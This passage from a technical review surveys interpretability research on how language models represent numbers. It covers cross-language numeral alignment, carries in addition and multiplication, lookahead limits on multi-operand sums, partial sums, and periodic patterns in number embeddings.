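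In the closest experiment, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer models on modular arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 112. Each model learned two invented languages that had no tokens in common, and it never saw a translation.

Addition alone leaves open which number is which. Doubling every number turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is just as true. More generally, one can relabel every operand and every result, modulo 113, by

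operand: x → kx + δ

result: x → kx + 2δ

for any k other than 0 and any δ, and every equation remains correct. That gives 12,656 relabellings, so training on addition gives a model no reason to match the 7 of one language with the 7 of the other. Subtraction removes some of this freedom: since a − a = 0 holds for every a, zero has to remain zero. Taking the larger of two numbers removes the rest when combined with addition. Doubling, for example, turns 56 into 112 and 57 into 1, which reverses their order.

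Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 models on each combination of operations. They ran problems in one language and read the answer with the other language's output tokens, where guessing is right 0.9% of the time. They also measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction) between the two languages' vectors for the same result.

| Operations in training | Average cosine similarity | Zero read correctly | Other numbers read correctly |
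|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.015 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Subtraction | −0.008 | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.039 | 65.8% | 0.6% |
| Addition and maximum | 0.843 | 27.3% | 12.3% |

Yet even the models trained only on addition represented the results from both languages in nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace. Removing the directions found in one language reduced accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. Two languages can therefore depend on the same subspace even if no number is represented the same way in both. Showing that "7" and "siete" share a representation of quantity requires swapping specific numbers, because an ablation would give the same result whether or not they share one.

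The alignment also affected how well learning transferred between the languages. A classifier trained in one language to recognise a particular result was tested in the other, where chance is 50%. When the models had been trained on addition and subtraction, it recognised 0 with 80.8% accuracy but 1 with only 52.1%. With addition and maximum, it reached about 77% for both. Real languages offer more clues than these invented ones, including translations and the digits most of them share, so large models may align numbers without needing such constraints.

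### Where conversion fails

Notation can greatly affect a model's accuracy, which suggests that models don't always convert numbers to a common quantity first. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) replaced the ordinary digits in 336 calculations with those of 20 other scripts. They gave the calculations to four large models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy fell by about 66–87% on average, although the models could translate most of the same scripts into ordinary digits when asked. Evidently, a model that can convert a numeral doesn't necessarily do so during a calculation.

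Unfamiliar digits are only part of the cause. Reddy and colleagues first combined foreign digits with English words for the operations, and accuracy rose substantially when they put those words in a language that uses the script. Listing the corresponding ordinary digits in the prompt helped most. Accuracy was also lower for scripts that need more tokens per digit. Punctuation affected accuracy even with ordinary digits, and the models did worst when a comma marked the decimals and points grouped the thousands, as in 922.436,38.

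*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a similar gap between the information available in models and their answers. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50–70% of the time when asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. Linear classifiers trained on the models' vectors picked the larger number in 93.5–98.9% of cases, though the comparison may have happened in the classifiers rather than in the models.

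The low scores are partly due to the prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which was the correct answer in the prompt's single example. Reversing the order in that example made Llama-2 always choose the first. More examples improved every model, though the small ones still guessed when the numbers were very close. GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% with one example.

Scientific notation may also become readable too late in the network. Probes for it worked best near the top, and models whose probes worked better in the first three layers gave better answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 94.8%, but the extra objective slightly hurt Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers did not change the vectors of a running model to test whether its answer would change to match.

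Number words are also difficult because they often leave the arithmetic unstated. French builds 29 as 20 + 9 and Bengali as 30 − 1. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested two early reasoning models on ten competition puzzles about unfamiliar number systems, with invented words in place of the real ones. The models could not solve the puzzles consistently, but OpenAI's o1-mini solved nearly all of them when familiar signs such as + and × were added. The models seemed to have more trouble working out the unstated operations than carrying them out, though the sample is small and the models are old.

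Even an ordinary numeral such as 911 can be a quantity or just a string of digits. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance on a logarithmic scale explained 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance, the number of character changes that turn one string into the other, explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Labelling the numbers as integers lowered the share explained by edit distance to 16%, and labelling them as strings raised it to 31%.

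Such ratings can affect practical choices. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two available concentrations was closer to a target, with options such as 231 and 357 for a target of 331. The correct choice is 357, but 231 differs from the target in only one digit, which led to wrong answers. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the mixture to a conflict between treating the digits as a number and treating them as a string. Digit circles offer another explanation. Since 331 and 231 differ only on the hundreds circle, a model that encodes each digit separately would represent them as similar even if it treated both as numbers.

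## Carries in the addition of two numbers

A language model could add 17 and 35 by columns, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, or it could reach 52 by a method that doesn't use a carry. Researchers have found good evidence of carries in small networks trained only on arithmetic, but attempts to change a carry inside pretrained language models have mostly failed.

### Adding without a carry

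In the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J, the angles of 17 and 35 on a circle of period 100 add up to the angle of 52. This gives the tens digit without any step that checks whether 7 + 5 reaches ten.

A probe can find a carry even in a model that adds this way. Suppose the vector at the last token contains the units digits of both operands, a₀ and b₀, and the last digit of the sum, s₀, each along its own direction. Then

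carry = (a₀ + b₀ − s₀) / 10

The carry from the ones column can be calculated by adding the ones digits of the two numbers, subtracting the ones digit of their sum, and dividing by 10. For 17 + 35, the carry is (7 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 1, and for 21 + 42 it is (1 + 2 − 3) / 10 = 0. A linear probe can do this calculation itself, even if the model doesn't. Yan's probes decoded carries from Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost perfectly by layer 19, but the sum was just as decodable by then, so the result doesn't show that the model adds column by column.

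### Small networks that carry

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a network with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit is a token, and the network writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it reaches the column that produces it. Quirke and Barez divide the task into five subtasks:

- Base Add: add the two digits of a column and keep only the last digit of the result
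- Make Carry 1: check whether the two digits add up to ten or more
- Make Sum 9: check whether they add up to exactly 9
- Use Carry 1: add the carry from the column to the right
- Use Sum 9: pass a carry on through a column that adds up to 9

A column that adds up to 9 produces no carry by itself, but it does if it receives one. The rule that Quirke and Barez attribute to the network is, in effect,

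sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + Cᵢ₋₁ + Nᵢ₋₁ × Cᵢ₋₂) mod 10

where Cᵢ is 1 if the digits in column i add up to ten or more, and Nᵢ is 1 if they add up to 9. For the thousands digit of the answer, one head adds the two thousands digits, another checks the hundreds for a carry or a 9, and the third checks the tens for a carry. The MLP then has to turn 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into a digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorised all 60, but they did not test this.

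Ablations fit the proposed roles. On questions without carries, replacing the output of the Base Add head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. A failure that the rule predicts is better evidence. The rule uses only the two columns to the right, which is enough for 45 + 55. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that add up to 9, so the rule gives 0000 instead of 1000, and the network does have a high loss on such problems. Quirke and Barez did not move a carry from one problem to another. A successful swap would have been more direct evidence that these heads compute carries.

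Other small networks also add digits and handle carries in separate parts. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found separate heads for these two steps in a one-layer network, which had trouble learning consecutive carries. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second, attention determines which columns need a carry and the MLP adds it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence for this arrangement in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

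*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) extends Quirke and Barez's scheme to longer chains of carries by giving each column three possible states. The digits 6 and 7 always produce a carry, 2 and 3 never do, and 5 and 4 produce one only if the column to the right does. With these states, a network can determine in a single pass that the sum of 555 and 448 begins with a 1.

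### A carry on a ring

Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. If S is the sum of the digit products in a column and γ is the carry coming in, then

digit = (S + γ) mod 10

outgoing carry = (S + γ) / 10, rounded down

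Carries in their data reached 30. Three training runs with a space between all digits reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while a single run without spaces reached 1%. The network predicts each digit at the space just before it, so the spaces may help by providing positions that don't also have to represent a digit.

After the fourth of six layers, the vectors at the space before the thousands digit form a ring, and their angle on the ring varies with the incoming carry. By the last layer, they group by the digit the network will output next.

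To test whether the network uses this position, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems with different carries but the same column sum, or the closest available. If the column sum is 47, for example, the digit is 7 with a carry of 10 and should be 2 with a carry of 5. Copying the vector at this space from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10 produced the expected digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. At these depths, copying vectors at other positions had almost no effect. When the researchers tried other differences between the two carries, the digit shifted from the network's original prediction by the right amount in 95–100% of cases.

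Because the column sums match, the vector might hold the total, S + γ, rather than the carry alone, as Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge. Testing pairs with different column sums could settle this. For example, if the donor has a column sum of 43 and a carry of 5, and the base problem has a column sum of 47, copying the carry would give 47 + 5 = 52 and the digit 2, but copying the total would give 43 + 5 = 48 and the digit 8.

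Copying the vector at the ten-thousands digit's own space had no effect through the fourth layer. At the third and fourth layers, copying the vector at the space one digit further left changed the ten-thousands digit as expected in 36–39% of cases, so the carry into that column was available there. The same carry also affects the next digit up, so the network needs it at that space too.

### The carry in the MIB benchmark

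Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, tests whether pretrained models have a carry variable. In its example, 17 + 25 receives the carry of 30 + 47, which is 0, and should therefore give 32. Mueller and colleagues searched every layer of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B at two positions, the last token of the second operand and the last token of the prompt. They compared five ways of choosing what to swap:

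- DAS, with 16 trained directions
- a mask that learns which entries of the vector to swap
- the same kind of mask over principal components
- the same kind of mask over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the vector as a large set of features, few of which are active at once
- the whole vector

The table gives the IIA, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

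| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask over vector entries | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask over principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole vector | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. Even those signs are doubtful because of how they chose the donors. They picked half at random and the other half to change the carry while keeping the rest of the calculation as similar as possible. For 17 + 75 = 92, for example, a donor of the second kind is 11 + 71 = 82. Without its carry, 17 + 75 would also give 82, so the expected answer after the swap is the donor's answer. A swap can therefore succeed on such pairs by copying the donor's whole answer, or just its tens digit.

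A swap that does nothing would score about 25% overall. It is right on about half of the random pairs, where both problems often have the same carry, and on none of the specially chosen pairs. A swap that copies the donor's answer would score about 50%, because it is right on all the specially chosen pairs but almost none of the random ones. Llama's average with DAS is 54%, barely above this second baseline.

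DAS seemed to find a carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers when the donors were specially chosen, but the search failed completely with random donors. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead.

The models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that methods such as DAS can't isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition in which one team added a nonlinear function to DAS. For the carry variable in Llama, this variant averaged 53% and reached 65% at the best layer, no better than ordinary DAS, although it improved results on other tasks. Arad and colleagues warn that very expressive methods can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have.

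### Changing one digit of the answer

Some neurons mainly affect one digit of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for such neurons with Fisher scores. A neuron scores highly for the units if its activation differs between problems with different units digits, such as 7 + 1 and 2 + 5, but is similar across problems with the same units digits. The researchers calculated the scores on three-digit problems without carries, for MLP neurons at the last token in the layers after information about the operands reaches it. The groups selected for the units, tens and hundreds overlap little, although together they cover about 60% of the neurons in each of these layers in Llama 3 8B.

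The researchers then replaced one group's activations with those from another problem. For 123 + 456 = 579 and the donor 123 + 562 = 685, swapping the units group should give 575, the tens group 589 and the hundreds group 679. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on 200 such pairs, with the selection threshold that worked best for each group. The last column is the share of probability that moved to answers other than the eight possible combinations of base and donor digits.

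| Group swapped | Model gives the expected answer | Rise in its probability (points) | Moved to other answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Tens | 33% | 22.8 | 26.1 |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 45.6 | 24.8 |

The intended digit usually changed much more than the others, but the swaps were far from precise. The units swap also raised the probability of an answer with both the donor's tens and units digits by 10.6 percentage points. The swaps gave the expected answer in 44–54% of cases in OLMo 2 7B, but in only 15–33.5% in Llama 3 70B.

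A further experiment tested sums with carries. In one pair, the base was 347 + 231 = 578 and the donor was 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. Swapping in the donor's activations for the units group should give 582 if that group passes on the carry, and 572 if it supplies only the digit 2. Across 200 pairs, the swap raised the probability of the answer without the carry much more than that of the answer with it. The same happened when the tens group received activations from a problem with a carry into the hundreds. *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

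The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A neuron that responds only to carries would have stayed inactive on the problems used to calculate the Fisher scores, so the researchers could not have selected it. The experiment shows that the selected neurons mostly don't transmit carries, but not that other neurons do.

An answer of 582 would also have been ambiguous. It is the number ending in 2 closest to 578, so a model that combines a rough size with an exact last digit could reach it without a carry. Separating the pairs by how far the last digit moved would help test this. Such a model should favour the answer one ten higher when the digit drops by more than five, as it does from 8 to 2, and the answer without the carry when it drops by less than five.

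Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, shows a different pattern. Before it writes the first digit, the hundreds group covers 70–90% of the neurons in each layer. A tens group is large only in layers 28 to 31, and there is no units group. The tens group may help determine whether to carry into the hundreds digit. This would fit earlier evidence that models look only one digit ahead.

### Opposite carries across training checkpoints

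Many models write out their working before they answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether later training changes how a model represents carries while it writes out its working. Dalton studied three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct but looked for representations of carries in only the first and last. The first had been trained on example answers, and the last had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

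Dalton paired each problem that had a carry into a given column with one that did not, and made sure that a swap should change only one digit of the answer. In 2317 + 4135 = 6452, for example, removing the carry into the tens should give 6442. A swap counted as a full success only if the model then gave exactly the predicted answer.

At the end of the prompt, linear probes recognised incoming carries with 71% accuracy in the earlier version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. Pushing the vector along the probes' directions changed the answer no more than pushing it in random directions. DAS selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but swapping them gave the predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 test pairs in the earlier version and 12.5% in the final one.

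Dalton tried activation patching at every layer and with three lengths of text on 16 problems, then chose to patch layer 27 at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. Dalton measured how far the patch moved the log odds from the original digit towards the predicted one, in nats. A shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On 64 new pairs, the average effect was −0.006 nats in the earlier version and −0.016 in the final one, and no patch produced the predicted answer.

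Dalton also patched reasoning that the models had written freely, by copying vectors from one version into the other. Only 15 of 128 pairs had complete reasoning with a clear place to patch. The table gives the effects at layer 27, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Vectors from | Copied into | Effect on the digit (nats) | Effect on the whole answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.50) | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.14) |
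| Earlier version | Final version | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.55) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.14) |
| Final version | Earlier version | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.42) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.19) |
| Final version | Final version | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.47) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.30) |

The effects on the digit are positive but small, since even 0.38 nats multiplies the odds by less than 1.5. Copying within a version did not work better than copying between versions, as it should have if later training had changed how the model represents carries. Dalton treats these results as exploratory because the sample is small and the controlled test had failed.

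These failures are weak evidence about how a model adds without writing out its working, because here the model can often recover a carry from its own text. Dalton found that blocking attention to a statement that uses a carry harmed the answers about as much as blocking attention to a random statement. Also blocking the preceding statement, where the model usually works out the carry, disrupted the final version more than blocking two random statements. A patch next to the calculation may therefore fail because the model reads the carry from earlier in the text.

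### Why a search for a carry can fail

The simplest explanation is that the model has no carry variable. This is plausible for Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues found neurons that write the sum as positions on circles with periods from 2 to 100. A sum represented this way already contains the correct tens digit. But the model still solved 24% of additions without those neurons, so it could also have another method that does use carries.

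A search can also miss a carry by testing the wrong place. In the multiplication network, patching only the space before the ten-thousands digit would have revealed no carry in the first four layers, although the carry was available one digit further left. A wrong position is less likely for Llama-3.1-8B, because Yan's experiments on Llama-3 suggest that everything needed for the answer reaches the last token by the middle layers, and MIB searched that token in every layer. The search could still have missed a carry that existed only among the neurons of one MLP, which might use it to compute the tens digit without writing it to the residual stream.

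A model may represent carries differently from how the hypothesis assumes. In longer additions, it might distinguish three states, as *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* proposes. A search for a yes-or-no variable would then treat a column that adds up to 9 like one that can't produce a carry. The direction that represents a carry could also depend on the surrounding digits. Yan found such a dependence for the digits of the answer. A direction that changed the tens digit of one sum often failed on sums with a different hundreds digit.

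Testing the search methods on a network known to use carries would help narrow this down. Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication network is a good candidate, once pairs with different column sums have confirmed that it represents the carry itself. If MIB's methods found the carry there but still failed on Llama-3.1-8B, the methods would be a less likely cause of the failure.

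## Sums of three or more numbers

With a third operand, a model has more ways to reach an answer. For 28 + 37 + 49, it could keep a running total, first 65 and then 114, and researchers could look for the partial sum 65 and change it. It could also add by columns. The units give 8 + 7 + 9 = 24, so the carry is 2, and the tens give 2 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 11. With k numbers, the carry can be as large as k − 1 (for k up to ten). Or the model could combine all three numbers at once, for example by adding three angles on each circle of a helix, in which case there would be no partial sum or carry to find.

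Models' accuracy falls quickly as operands are added. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each number of operands. With one solved example in the prompt, Llama-3-8B solved 98% of sums with three operands, 60% with four and 11% with six. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the decline to carries, which a model has to predict when it writes the answer from left to right.

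### Looking one column ahead

In 147 + 255 = 402, the carry from the units causes a carry from the tens, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. Baeumel and colleagues trained a linear probe for each digit of the answer at the last token of two-operand sums, to see which digits were available when the model wrote the first one.

In Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, the probes read the hundreds digit with high accuracy and the tens digit less well. For the units digit, their accuracy stayed below 24% at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. Llama 3 writes all three digits as a single token, so they have to be readable, and the probes could read all of them.

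From this, Baeumel and colleagues derive a heuristic that looks only one column ahead. Suppose the digits in the next column add up to t. The heuristic ignores whatever carry that column may receive, so it knows only that the carry coming out of it lies between two values:

lowest carry = t / 10, rounded down

highest carry = (t + k − 1) / 10, rounded down

If the two values are equal, the carry is certain. If they differ, the heuristic picks one of them at random.

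### Why more operands leave more carries undecided

Let r be the last digit of t. The two values differ only if adding k − 1 takes t past the next multiple of ten, which happens when

r + (k − 1) ≥ 10, or r ≥ 11 − k

If the operands' digits are random, r is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, because the last number added is equally likely to give any subtotal any ending. The carry is undecided when r is one of the k − 1 digits from 11 − k to 9, which happens in (k − 1)/10 of cases for k from 2 to 10.

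With two operands, a pair of digits leaves the carry undetermined only when the digits sum to 9, which happens in 10% of cases. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so the carry is 1 whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry is 0 or 1 depending on the units.

With four operands, endings of 7, 8 and 9 are all problems, which makes 30%. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28. The units can contribute up to 3, so the total for the column is between 28 and 31 and the carry is 2 or 3. (The units add up to 21, so the correct carry is 3 and the answer is 901.)

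A random choice between two carries is right half the time. The heuristic should therefore get the first digit right with probability 1 − (k − 1)/20.

### Predicted and measured accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues calculate the predictions differently, treating every possible column sum as equally likely. For two operands, a sum of 9 therefore counts as one case out of 19. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, ten times as common as 0 or 18, so their method underestimates the failures. The table compares both predictions with the models' accuracy on the first digit when the prompt includes one solved example.

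| Operands | Undecided carries | Predicted, random digits | Predicted by Baeumel and colleagues | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 88% | 91% | 81% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 83% | 84% | 71% |
| 6 | 50% | 75% | 77% | 78% | 69% |

Gemma follows the predicted decline closely but stays above the figure for random digits throughout, while Mistral falls below it from four operands on. Without the solved example, both models do much worse on long sums. With eight operands, Gemma gets 16% of first digits right and Mistral 44%, whereas the heuristic would get about 65%. Baeumel and colleagues suspect the models saw few such sums in training.

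A more specific test used two-operand sums in which the tens digits add up to 9. In 100 of them, the units produce a carry (246 + 155 = 401), and in another 100 they don't (256 + 142 = 398). Gemma got the first digit right in 81% of the sums with a carry and 86% of those without, and Mistral in 77% and 71%. Both models were right at least 99% of the time on sums where one column was enough to determine the carry, so the errors occur where the heuristic predicts them. But if a model used no information from the units, its answers wouldn't depend on which set a sum came from, and its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Gemma's add up to 167% and Mistral's to 148%, so both models must be using some information from the units column. That would also explain why they exceed the 95% accuracy predicted for random digits.

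The heuristic also leaves much of the decline unexplained. The units digit of the answer doesn't depend on a carry, so a short lookahead should never cause errors there. Yet with four operands and a solved example, Gemma got that digit right only 73% of the time and Mistral 66%. These models apparently have trouble adding four digits in a column even when no carry comes into it. Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to sums of seven numbers are often off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, which also suggests errors within single columns.

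Llama 3 solved all the two-operand sums with a 9 in the tens, so it can handle a carry that passes through several columns within a single token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested it on six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the 3 at the end of the first token depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply for such sums, but not when the carry started in the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 also looks just one digit ahead, though this limit seems to apply only to digits in the next token.

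All of this evidence comes from probes and accuracy tests. Nobody in these experiments changed a digit or a carry inside the model.

### Running totals at earlier positions

If a model keeps a running total, it would most naturally store it in the text between the numbers. In 13 + 24 + 41, the vector at the second plus sign could already hold 37. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) searched for such totals in Qwen-72B using a probe, a small neural network that had to pick the total so far from ten possible values.

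| Total of the first | Best accuracy, first ten layers | Best accuracy, later layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 92% | 100% |
| 3 numbers | 92% | 99% |
| 4 numbers | 92% | 74% |
| 5 numbers | 87% | 62% |
| 6 numbers (at the equals sign) | 75% | 37% |

Chen and colleagues believe that the model passes the total along the formula and loses precision on the way. But if attention has brought the numbers to the plus sign, the probe may be adding them itself. This is especially likely in the first ten layers, where the probe's best accuracy did not change when the prompt told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple". In later layers the best accuracy fell considerably, so the totals there are at least related to the task the model was given.

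The order of addition is also unclear. For a + b + c + d, the full sum was most readable at a later layer than b + c + d, which was most readable several layers after c + d. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model adds one number at a time rather than in pairs. But adding from left to right would produce a + b + c, not b + c + d, before the full sum.

Their one intervention stopped every token after the first plus sign from attending to the first number, but let those tokens attend to the plus sign. Qwen-72B still solved some sums of single-digit numbers, though far fewer than before. This shows that information about the first number can reach the answer through the plus sign. It doesn't show whether the model computes partial sums, because only one number has appeared by the first plus sign. A better test would have stopped tokens after the second plus sign from attending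 to the first two numbers, since the model would then have had to rely on what it had stored at that plus sign about both.

Mamidanna and colleagues found strong evidence against stored totals in Llama-3-8B. Their reduced model, which can combine numbers only at the last token, still solved 99.5% of the sums of the form A + B + C that the full model got right. Three heads deliver the operands to the last token, one for each operand. The model therefore doesn't need to store A + B at an earlier position. (A − B + C is different. Llama-3-8B solved only 30% of these problems, and the reduced model kept 31% of the correct answers, but Llama-3.1-8B had no such difficulty.)

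The two studies may be compatible. Mamidanna and colleagues used at most three numbers, each no larger than 100 and represented by a single token. Chen and colleagues gave longer sums to Qwen, which splits numbers into digits.

### Partial results at the last token

Even if the model combines information about the three operands only at the last token, the MLPs there could add two of them before adding the third. This has often been hard to test because the models can't do the task. Stolfo and colleagues used questions with two operations, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others, and GPT-J answered fewer than 10% correctly. They therefore fine-tuned the smaller Pythia 2.8B, which raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%.

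They then replaced MLP outputs with those from another question, as in their two-operand experiments. Late MLPs at the last token accounted for 13.5% of the total effect before fine-tuning and 24.7% after. The part of the network that writes the result of two-operand problems thus became more important as the model learned to solve three-operand ones.

When both questions had the same result, the share in the fine-tuned model fell to 13.6%, a much smaller drop than in Pythia's two-operand problems. Some of these MLPs may therefore write something besides the final result. It could be a partial result, which usually differs between two such questions. But the operands differ too, so the experiment can't separate the effects of partial results and operands.

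In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel and colleagues reported that GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of problems such as 75 + 16 − 48. In 62% of cases, the logit lens showed no more than one operand arriving at the last token, and they suggested that this is why the model fails. But the logit lens also often showed only one operand in two-operand sums, which the model is good at.

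A partial result is easier to spot when the order of operations requires it. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3, where the model should compute 9 before 11. In 63.6% of the 4,401 prompts the model answered correctly, the intermediate value was the logit lens's top token at some layer. It first appeared between layers 16 and 27, always after an MLP. However, the operands ranged from 1 to 9, so the intermediate value was often also an operand, as in 3 × 1, and the study does not report how often unrelated numbers of similar size were the top token.

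Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues switched off attention in single layers, which made the intermediate value appear less often. They also swapped selected entries between the vectors for the plus and multiplication signs, which in some examples moved the answer towards the one given by the wrong order of operations. They never replaced the 9 with another number to see whether the answer changed to match.

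### Swapping a partial sum

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested directly for partial sums in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and used DAS to search for each operand, each sum of two operands and the complete sum. If the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the donor is 3 + 9 + 5, swapping in the donor's sum of the first two numbers should give 12 + 8 = 20. Swapping in its sum of the last two should give 4 + 14 = 18, and swapping in its complete sum should give 17.

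Up to layer 4, each operand could be swapped by itself. At layer 11, only the complete sum could be swapped. In the layers between, swapping the sum of the first two numbers or swapping the third number worked best, but neither worked reliably. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this grouping to the model reading from left to right, since the first number is already available when the model processes the second.

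Swapping X + Y would also work if the subspace held X and Y separately, so comparing it with swapping X or Y alone is more informative than its success by itself. In the middle layers, X + Y could be swapped more reliably than either operand alone, as expected if the model had begun to combine them.

Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the success was only partial because, at any one layer, the model may have merged different numbers in different problems. At layer 7, they sorted the 1,000 possible problems by which causal model's swaps worked on them. When they required an IIA of 90% or more, combinations of causal models covered more problems than any single one. This supports the idea only weakly, because they sorted the problems using the same swaps that they then scored, and having more causal models to choose from makes a good fit easier to find.

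It is also unclear how much this small network resembles a large language model. Its 2,560 training examples came from only 1,000 possible sums, so it probably saw most of them and could have memorised many answers. A similar experiment on Llama-3-8B could intervene on the last token just after layer 16, when information about all three operands has reached it. With 17 + 35 + 21 as the base and 12 + 14 + 30 as the donor, swapping in the donor's sum of the first two numbers should give 26 + 21 = 47. If 17 could no longer be swapped by itself at that point, the model would very likely have added the first two numbers before the third.

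## How training text and tokenization shape numeric representations

Number vectors repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in models from many developers. This pattern comes largely from the training text, in which some numbers are much more common than their neighbours. But a model can show the pattern without separating numbers by their last digit. Tokenization also shapes how models represent numbers, partly because it determines how much of an answer the model must compute before writing each token.

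### Periods of 2, 5 and 10 in simple counts

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the Fourier transform to the number-token embeddings of many systems. Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent models such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. However, the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B barely show these periodic patterns.

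Fu and colleagues counted how often each number token occurs in a large collection of web pages and found spikes at the same periods in the counts alone, without any model. This is probably because people prefer round numbers, so 50 is more common than 49 or 51. A peak at every tenth number also produces spikes at periods of 5 and 2, because both divide 10 evenly.

A model could therefore acquire the spikes just by learning how common each number is. To find out whether models learn more than that, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the remainder of a number n after division by T from its embedding. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa:

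κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

This is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

### A spike without separate digits

Let F(ν) be the Fourier coefficient of the embeddings at frequency ν. The total power at period T and its fractions is

Φ_T = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖²

Now sort N numbers into T groups by remainder. If μ_r is the average embedding of group r and μ is the average of all of them, then

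Φ_T / N = the average of ‖μ_r − μ‖² over the T groups

The power thus measures how far apart the group averages are. It contains no information about how widely the numbers in each group are scattered around their average. Fu and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can read the remainder better than guessing.
- For any power C, however large, and any margin ε, however small, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear probe beats guessing by more than ε.

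Their example for the second part needs only one coordinate:

e(n) = A × (n mod 10) + B × (n / 10, rounded down)

The table shows some values for A = 5.

| n | e(n) for B = 0.03 | e(n) for B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 |
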